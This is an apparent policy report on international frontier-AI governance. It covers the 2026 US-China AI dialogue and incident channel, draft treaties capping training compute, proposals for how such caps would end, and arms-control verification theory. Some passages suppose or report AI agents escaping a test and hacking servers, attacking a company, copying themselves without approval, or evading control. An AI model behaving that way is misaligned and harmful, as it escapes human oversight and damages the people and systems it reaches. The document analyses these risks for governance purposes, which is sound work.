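A major power's refusal to sign an AI declaration does not remove any limits if the text contains none. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 military declaration, but neither accepted inspections or gave up a weapon by doing so. The American endorsements at Bletchley and Seoul did not prevent the next administration from declining to sign in Paris. If both powers had signed in A Coruña, each could still have decided for itself what to disclose. Chatham House warns that seeking consensus can reduce texts to the lowest common denominator. The New Delhi declaration, which won broad support but contained no firm commitments, is a good example.

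Governments still act as if the wording of these declarations matters. The United States apparently bargained over the Paris statement before refusing it, and some countries worried about how concrete the A Coruña principles were. They may have feared that a later conference would treat a voluntary principle as already agreed. That fear is reasonable, since the talks on autonomous weapons moved from general principles to elements of an instrument within a few years. RSIS calls endorsement a "barometer" of how willing states are to limit military AI.

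A government's refusal to endorse a declaration is probably a better guide to its policy than an endorsement, because refusing attracts criticism and endorsing usually doesn't. After Paris, the United States rejected global governance at the UN, voted against talks on autonomous weapons, declined the A Coruña text and opposed the scientific panel. Anyone who took the Paris refusal seriously would have predicted most of these decisions. Interpreting the US endorsement in New Delhi as a change in policy would mean ignoring what Kratsios said there.

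Explaining a refusal still requires other evidence. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement, but Britain signed at A Coruña a year later. China declined two of the three military texts but supported UN talks on the same subject, so its refusals may reflect distrust of a forum led by Western countries and their allies, as well as reluctance to accept limits.

Declarations can also have practical effects. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and more companies presented safety frameworks at Seoul. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought progress on security risks now needed a separate, narrower process, partly because Washington might find it less threatening than broad regulation. American behaviour since then gives this idea some support. In September 2026, a year after Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN, the same administration agreed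 to a dialogue on AI with China alone.

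## Talks between the United States and China on AI

In September 2026, the Trump administration and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, the two governments' second attempt at regular talks. The first, under President Biden, produced a single meeting.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the North American department of the Chinese foreign ministry, led a group that included officials from the science ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator.

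The Americans had said in advance that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, which ruled out any bargain over the export controls on AI chips, China's main grievance. After the talks, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

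Biden and Xi got further six months later. On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, so neither can easily deny it. But they gave up little by agreeing, because the United States had announced a similar policy in 2022 and the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could still let AI analyse radar warnings or propose targets.

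### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

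The dialogue started in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held the first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Before the visit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public position was slightly different. On 24 September he told his hosts that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to the full text of his speech in Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026).

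### One dialogue with two names

The White House published its account late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
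|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a communication channel for "AI incidents" |
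| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Apart from the name, the wording is so close that officials must have worked it out together. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The difference in names is harmless while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it could cause trouble if they ever write rules. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, a channel for superintelligence incidents might cover nothing that has happened yet, while one for "AI incidents" could cover a faulty chatbot.

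A mandate to "exchange views" is at least as weak as one to "discuss". Neither text mentions limits on training or deployment, or any means of verification. China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". This appears to be separate from the AI channel.

At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement reflected the American preference for narrow safety talks and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He also called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global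 governance*. China can hold both positions without giving anything up as long as neither forum requires it to limit its own developers.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He had earlier suggested they might discuss AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) treated the speech as the launch of the dialogue, although by China's account one meeting had already taken place.

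Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. A day later in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no content or date for them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This is compatible with opposing global regulation, since Trump would have a veto over rules he negotiated with Xi alone. But in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, and it's hard to tell from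 one sentence whether he has changed his mind.

Only Bessent described a specific commitment. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is much looser. He did not define "major", and an officer who approves a computer's list of 500 targets in one minute is still "involved" in the decision. According to the Chinese account, Xi asked for AI in general to remain under human control, with no separate rule for armed forces. Nine months earlier, both governments had declined the A Coruña principles, which also made humans responsible for AI-powered weapons. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according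 to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The two teams were due to meet again for the dialogue on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The report was published before that date, so it shows only that the teams had been preparing an agenda and a list of participants.

### What Bessent and He can agree to

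Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva in 2024, and both have direct access to their presidents. Their authority over AI is less clear. The US Commerce Department licenses chip exports, the Pentagon decides how American forces use AI, and private companies run the models. In China, the internet regulator oversees AI services, and the armed forces answer to a commission that Xi chairs. The published texts authorise the two men to exchange views. To agree to any limit on AI development, they would need new instructions, and probably a decision by Trump and Xi.

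The dispute over selling chips to China suggests that Bessent's own authority is narrow. KJZZ reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Bessent complained that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which cites the Associated Press. After Shenzhen, Bessent played the dispute down and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. If so, he could relay a Chinese request for chips to Washington but couldn't grant it himself.

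Holding the AI talks within the trade talks lets the same negotiators offer concessions on tariffs in return for concessions on AI, but it also exposes the AI talks to disputes about other subjects. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China has cut off talks over unrelated disputes before, as it did with climate talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

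### What an incident channel needs

When the two governments announced the channel, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

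Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. That leaves unclear which models count as a country's own. If a Chinese company publishes a model and criminals in a third country use it to attack a hospital, China may not feel responsible for warning anyone. Bessent says attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models, so this case would probably come up early.

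Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and starts breaking into servers in Shanghai. The company's engineers would probably be the first to know. They would have to report it to the government within hours, and an official with technical staff would have to judge whether it was serious. Someone would then need permission to tell a rival government about an American company's failure. In China, whoever received the message would have to find the servers' owners and get them to act.

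The first step is the weakest, because a company in this position has reasons to keep quiet. It may not understand what happened, and a report could bring lawsuits or help its competitors. Only a legal duty would make prompt reporting reliable. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it allows 15 days in most cases and sends the reports to a state office. A law written for the channel would need a much shorter deadline and a federal agency to receive the reports. It would also have to protect trade secrets, or companies would disclose as little as they could.

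China's government can order companies to report more easily than the American government can, but orders do not guarantee prompt information. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, it built a system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but local officials in Wuhan still held back reports in the first weeks of COVID-19. Calls between the two governments may also go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

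Even so, warnings should be easier to agree on than limits on development. A government can benefit from a warning without giving up any capability or admitting inspectors, and the arrangement needs no Senate vote. The leading country has as much reason to want warnings as the one behind. Governments reached a similar agreement after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not admit until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. By the end of September, they had adopted a convention that requires states to report such accidents, lists the facts they must provide and makes each party name a contact point. It entered into force a month later. But fallout eventually exposes a government that stays silent, whereas investigators may never learn which country's model was behind a cyberattack, so the AI channel would depend more on each side's honesty.

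### A first step, or close to the limit

Several draft treaties on frontier AI would have the United States and China take the lead, so it matters whether these talks can grow. Optimists can point to 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June and a partial test ban in July. By comparing their tests in the AI dialogue, American and Chinese specialists may also come to agree on which models are dangerous, which a later treaty would need. Scientists reached a similar agreement in 1958 on what seismographs could detect. In May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that starting with easy subjects such as farm trade can build trust, but he put AI and chips among the contentious subjects.

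The other reading is that both governments will share warnings because doing so demands little of them, but will refuse anything that slows their own developers. In May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* already described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China threatened countermeasures. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics to test the détente. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because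 it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

For limits on frontier development, the second reading fits the evidence better so far. The governments' dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, and the guardrails they promised have no text. They still disagree about chips, as they did in Geneva in 2024. The 1963 comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the superpowers had been negotiating about a test ban for nearly five years before they agreed on the hotline. But the current dialogue is only a few months old. The case for optimism would be stronger if either government named the office that answers the channel or required its companies to report incidents, which it could do without the other's consent. It would also be stronger if He and Bessent kept meeting about AI after a breakdown in the tariff talks.

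## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI training and deployment

The US-China dialogue has no mandate to negotiate limits on AI, so researchers and campaigners have written the drafts. The most detailed comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published a fifteen-article draft with a commentary in November 2025. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

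### Fifteen articles against superintelligence

Article I commits the parties not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test a model for that ability. Scher and colleagues would like to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the other articles restrict the inputs used to build models.

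| Activity | Scale | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it first |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

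Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster that small could not easily break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the proposed limit, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, 500 times the limit. A country that joined would therefore have to restrict its companies to much less training compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it made navies scrap dozens of large warships. But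 the naval powers were glad to save the money, whereas AI companies have borrowed and spent heavily because they expect to build larger models.

The computation needed to train a model to a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so in a little under three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that used to take 2 × 10²⁵. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable, though some governments would consider it spying.

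An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The veto would cover even challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspicious site), so China could block an inspection in China. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the monitoring data and leaving them free to use their own intelligence services.

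Article XII is the hardest to imagine governments signing. As a last resort, it would let any party sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence, including in countries that had never joined. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway if they understood the danger, and that stating the conditions openly makes abuse less likely. But the parties cannot waive an outsider's right to defend itself, and a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia might well exercise that right.

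The amendment rule would also cause trouble. Any party may propose an amendment, but it takes effect for everyone once the Executive Council agrees, so a hundred other governments would be accepting in advance whatever the United States and China later decided. The draft has no terms for signature, ratification or entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from the day it enters into force. It also leaves open which countries would have to join before it bound anyone.

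### How the limits would end

The agreement would have unlimited duration. A party could leave after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a phrase taken from older arms treaties. The draft adds a harsher condition, requiring the departing country first to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain exposed to attack under Article XII if it then tried to build superintelligence.

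Most proposals say little about how limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at eight earlier treaties and finds that none of them names a goal that would bring the whole treaty to an end. They mainly say how a dissatisfied member can leave. For a cap on training compute, Finke considers several "relaxation conditions", meaning events after which the parties would raise the cap. A good condition would be accurate, in that it came true only when AI had become safe enough. The parties should also be able to verify it, and it should leave each of them enough control over its own policy. Finke rates the main options as follows:

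| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Control left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events, as judged by each state | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

No option does well on everything. Anyone can check a date, but companies that expected the cap to expire would spend the last years preparing to race. The parties care about progress in safety, but experts disagree on how to measure it, and companies would work hard to meet the letter of any test. The rating for incidents looks generous, because a few years without incidents from weak models is little evidence about strong ones. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause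 an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

Any party could also withdraw at four months' notice. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to train at the limit and has just started building a data centre for them. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Under a twelve-month rule, it would have to wait another eight months. Four months is short compared with other treaties, and the clause would equally help a party that merely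 wanted to race. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

These details matter before anyone signs, because a government that doesn't know how a limit will end has to allow for the worst case. Suppose it values the safety gained from a five-year cap at 3, but would lose 10 if the cap became permanent. It should join only if it thinks the chance of permanence is below 23 per cent. If its main rival could veto any relaxation, it might well put the chance higher than that and refuse the treaty, even though both countries would have accepted five years. Fear that the agreement will collapse suddenly can also keep governments out. A government that expects a collapse will want chips and staff in reserve, and the others will take those reserves as a sign that it plans to cheat.

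The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let either the United States or China keep the cap in place forever. Finke's plan would apparently let a single party end it after five years by refusing an extension. Finke's plan would be easier to join than the institute's draft but less likely to last.

### Danger signs, red lines and chips that cannot train

Other proposals try to ask less of governments at signing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Companies could continue development until an institute ordered a pause, which makes such a treaty easier for governments to accept. However, the delegates would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an unacceptable risk. If they left it vague,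 the argument would begin after a company had already spent billions on the model, and its government would be under pressure to find nothing wrong.

The campaigner Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". His case is strongest if the first clear sign of danger could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to respond. If problems appear gradually, a conditional treaty would lose less time than a moratorium that nobody signs.

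A third approach is a short list of prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures had signed when it appeared in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such a list by the end of 2026. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval. Few governments want either, so such a list should be easier to accept than a cap on training. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was a prohibition of this kind, though without legal force. But prohibitions on behaviour are harder to verify than a cap on training, which inspectors can check by counting chips, because a model might copy itself only in circumstances that no tester had thought to try.

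In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested limiting frontier AI training through chip hardware. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training. The pause would last perhaps ten years. The plan relies on the small number of companies that dominate the chip supply chain, and it would let AI businesses keep serving customers. Governments would still have to deal with the training chips already in data centres, and they would need China, which has its own growing chip industry, to make the same change.

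### The companies' calls and the governments' replies

Some frontier AI developers now want limits too. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and raised the subject again on 30 November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He proposes American legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models, and outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities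 passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.

Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay sets the company back, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Still, a law that slowed its competitors equally would set it back less than acting alone.

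OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would cross each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and would first have to show that they could reliably monitor what a model does. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says the company would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures eight days earlier. Unlike a count of FLOP, a measure of ability doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. But perplexity depends on the text used for the test, and a model that predicts text slightly better may be much better at hacking, or no better at all.

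Neither company has drafted a treaty, and part of Amodei's programme would make one harder to reach. He wants to stop shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. He argues that a larger American lead would let American companies be more careful. That may be true, but it gives Beijing no reason to limit its own developers, since that caution would depend on China staying behind. The council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is instead based on the idea that the two countries should be equals.

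The American government has not taken up the calls for restraint. Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, InfoCom notes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will control both houses from January and their leaders want a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto it. The measures closest to becoming law are three export bills that would restrain China's developers but not American ones.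 Amodei supports them, and legislators may add them to a defence act before the end of the year.

China also has not offered to cap training, though it has called for coordination on safety. Nautilus reports that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. At the UN in September, some leaders called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

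### Training limits and deployment limits

Several of these proposals mix limits on training with limits on deployment. The two kinds of limit differ in how easily negotiators could define them, check them and persuade governments to accept them.

A training limit is easier to define than a deployment limit because it can be stated as an amount of computing. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement over whether to count only the first stage of training or also later improvements and the computing a model does in use. Scher and colleagues count all computing that changes a model's internal numbers. Their total leaves out the extra computing that lets a finished model work longer on a hard question, which has become an important way to get better results. A deployment limit that covered only public release would still let a company use a model internally for months to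 write code and run experiments, which is the use Amodei's waiting period addresses. A rule that covered internal use would have to define when testing ends and use begins.

Inspectors would also find training easier to check than a company's internal use of its models. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips by its size, power lines and heat. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could permit only slow cables at a site where the operator claimed to do no training. Public release needs no inspectors, since any customer can see it. Internal use is much harder to check because inspectors would have to learn what the company was asking its model to do. Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult this would be, but expect it to get harder as models improve.

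Governments would accept limits on deployment more readily than limits on training. They already require tests before companies sell medicines or aircraft, and a developer that fails a test still has its model and can fix it. But because the developer keeps the model, deployment limits would reassure a rival less. If the United States promised not to deploy a certain model, China could not be sure that the Pentagon wasn't using it. A training cap would address that worry, but the country with the most computing power would lose the most from it, and the treaty would need that country's consent above all.

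### The draft at each stage

The American and Chinese presidents would both have to authorise negotiations before their governments could take up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. If either refused, the agreement would stall because of that president's fixed position, however long the current dialogue continued.

Each side would need instructions for its delegates. In Washington, the Commerce Department would have to agree to the rules on chip sales, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to accept foreign monitoring of their data centres. The Energy Department would object because the draft's definition of a chip cluster covers every supercomputer, including those it uses to maintain American nuclear weapons without testing them. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but China would still need assurance that those machines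 were not training AI. In Beijing, the internet regulator, the science ministry and the military commission would be involved. If the presidents wanted the deal but had not yet overruled their agencies, the talks would stall because the delegates would lack the authority to agree.

Negotiators would probably start with the threshold, but two other issues look harder to settle. The first is that the draft would give up the American lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues admit. A government that values the lead more than the safety would have no compromise threshold to propose. The second is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not sign as a state without China objecting. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement. That has worked for nuclear reactors, but Taiwan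 might be less willing to open its chip factories to a body in which China holds a veto.

In the United States, approval would take 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Because the Executive Council could amend the treaty without going back to the Senate, senators might insist on approving each amendment, which would slow down an agreement that depends on quick changes. A president could try to avoid the two-thirds vote by concluding an executive agreement instead. But stopping private companies from training models, and paying for any chips the government took, would probably still require both houses to pass laws.

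An agreement would probably have to require ratification by both the United States and China before it took effect, even though that would give each a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by those two countries alone might last a couple of years. The absence of other countries could weaken particular articles sooner. Controls on chip production, for example, would depend on the participation of the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

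The paper proposing the agreement says that "there does not yet exist the political will" for it. It judges that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. It therefore outlines a slower route that begins with a joint declaration and shared information, followed by secure channels between officials and then advance notice of large training runs. Only after that would the two countries negotiate a ban. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has yet agreed to notify the other before a large training run.

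## Does the record show that a frontier AI agreement must fail?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would meet trouble at almost every stage of treaty-making. A pessimist can go further and argue that no agreement to limit frontier AI could work, whatever its terms. The argument has five premises:

1. An effective limit needs every state that can train frontier models.
2. At least one of those states expects to gain more by continuing than by stopping.
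3. Nobody can check compliance without exposing what states must keep secret.
4. No government will therefore authorise its delegates to accept real limits.
5. Comparable attempts have failed.

### Who has to join, and what they expect to gain

A lasting cap on training needs every capable state to take part, because it is close to a weakest-link problem. A short cap needs fewer members. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could pause alone for perhaps a couple of years. But a cap would also increase the number of states whose participation matters. While the leaders keep advancing, a country with a tenth of their computing power stays behind. If they stopped, and the computing power needed for training kept falling at its recent rate, that country could match them in about two years. The United States and China could therefore start an agreement alone, but they would soon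 need other countries to join.

Whether a state expects to gain by continuing to develop AI depends on how bad its leaders think losing control of it would be, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Leaders' present beliefs support pessimism about an agreement, since neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to cap training. In the essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which appears to date from 2025, Leicht argues that the United States has little reason to want a treaty, because it can regulate its own companies without one and what it wants from other countries mostly concerns matters other than AI, such as manufacturing or military bases.

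Leicht's argument works for harms that American companies cause at home, but less well for dangerous Chinese models, which Bessent already complains about and American law cannot restrain. There is good evidence that some capable state would rather continue in 2026, but whether that will still be true in 2030 is a guess.

### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

Secrecy could defeat an agreement that both governments wanted. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from the premise that rivals who arm against each other would usually be better off agreeing not to, because they would save the money. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating, which is often used to explain the lack of such agreements, by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

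Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In a simplified version, suppose a secret weapons programme costs the first state 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. Success would leave the state 40 better off than if it were caught and punished, so the expected gain from the programme is 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 more than being punished. The state loses that 10 if the programme succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the programme fails and the other side detects it. If satellites and spies detect 30 per cent of failed attempts, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) × 10, or 4.4. That is less than the gain of 7, so cheating is worthwhile until detection reaches 62.5 per cent.

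Inspectors could raise the chance of detecting cheating to the required 62.5 per cent. But suppose that once it passes 50 per cent, they have learned so much that their government would rather attack, or build weapons of its own, than keep the agreement. Then no level of inspection suits both sides. If this happened only above 80 per cent, any chance of detection from 62.5 to 80 per cent would work. If it never happened, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

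The model also suggests that limits need the closest checks where cheating would most change the balance of power. Cheating on a ban on nuclear weapons changes that balance more than cheating on a limit of a hundred weapons, so the ban needs better detection. For AI, the detection needed depends largely on how much of an advantage a country would get from one illegal training run, which nobody knows.

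Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings: Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and to the office responsible for both his personal security and hiding weapons. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

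Between the world wars, governments limited large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors partly because they would have seen what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how many negotiations failed because of secrecy. Coe and Vaynman don't count all attempts at arms control, and they chose the settings for their variety, so their evidence shows that secrecy is a common obstacle but can't establish how often it occurs.

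### Inspecting missiles, 1987 to 2019

Negotiators have sometimes eased the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories.

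Coe and Vaynman report that in the second round the Americans asked for access to a single production plant. They had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987 and had destroyed all the banned missiles by the middle of 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and this time limit restricted what each side could learn about the other's forces.

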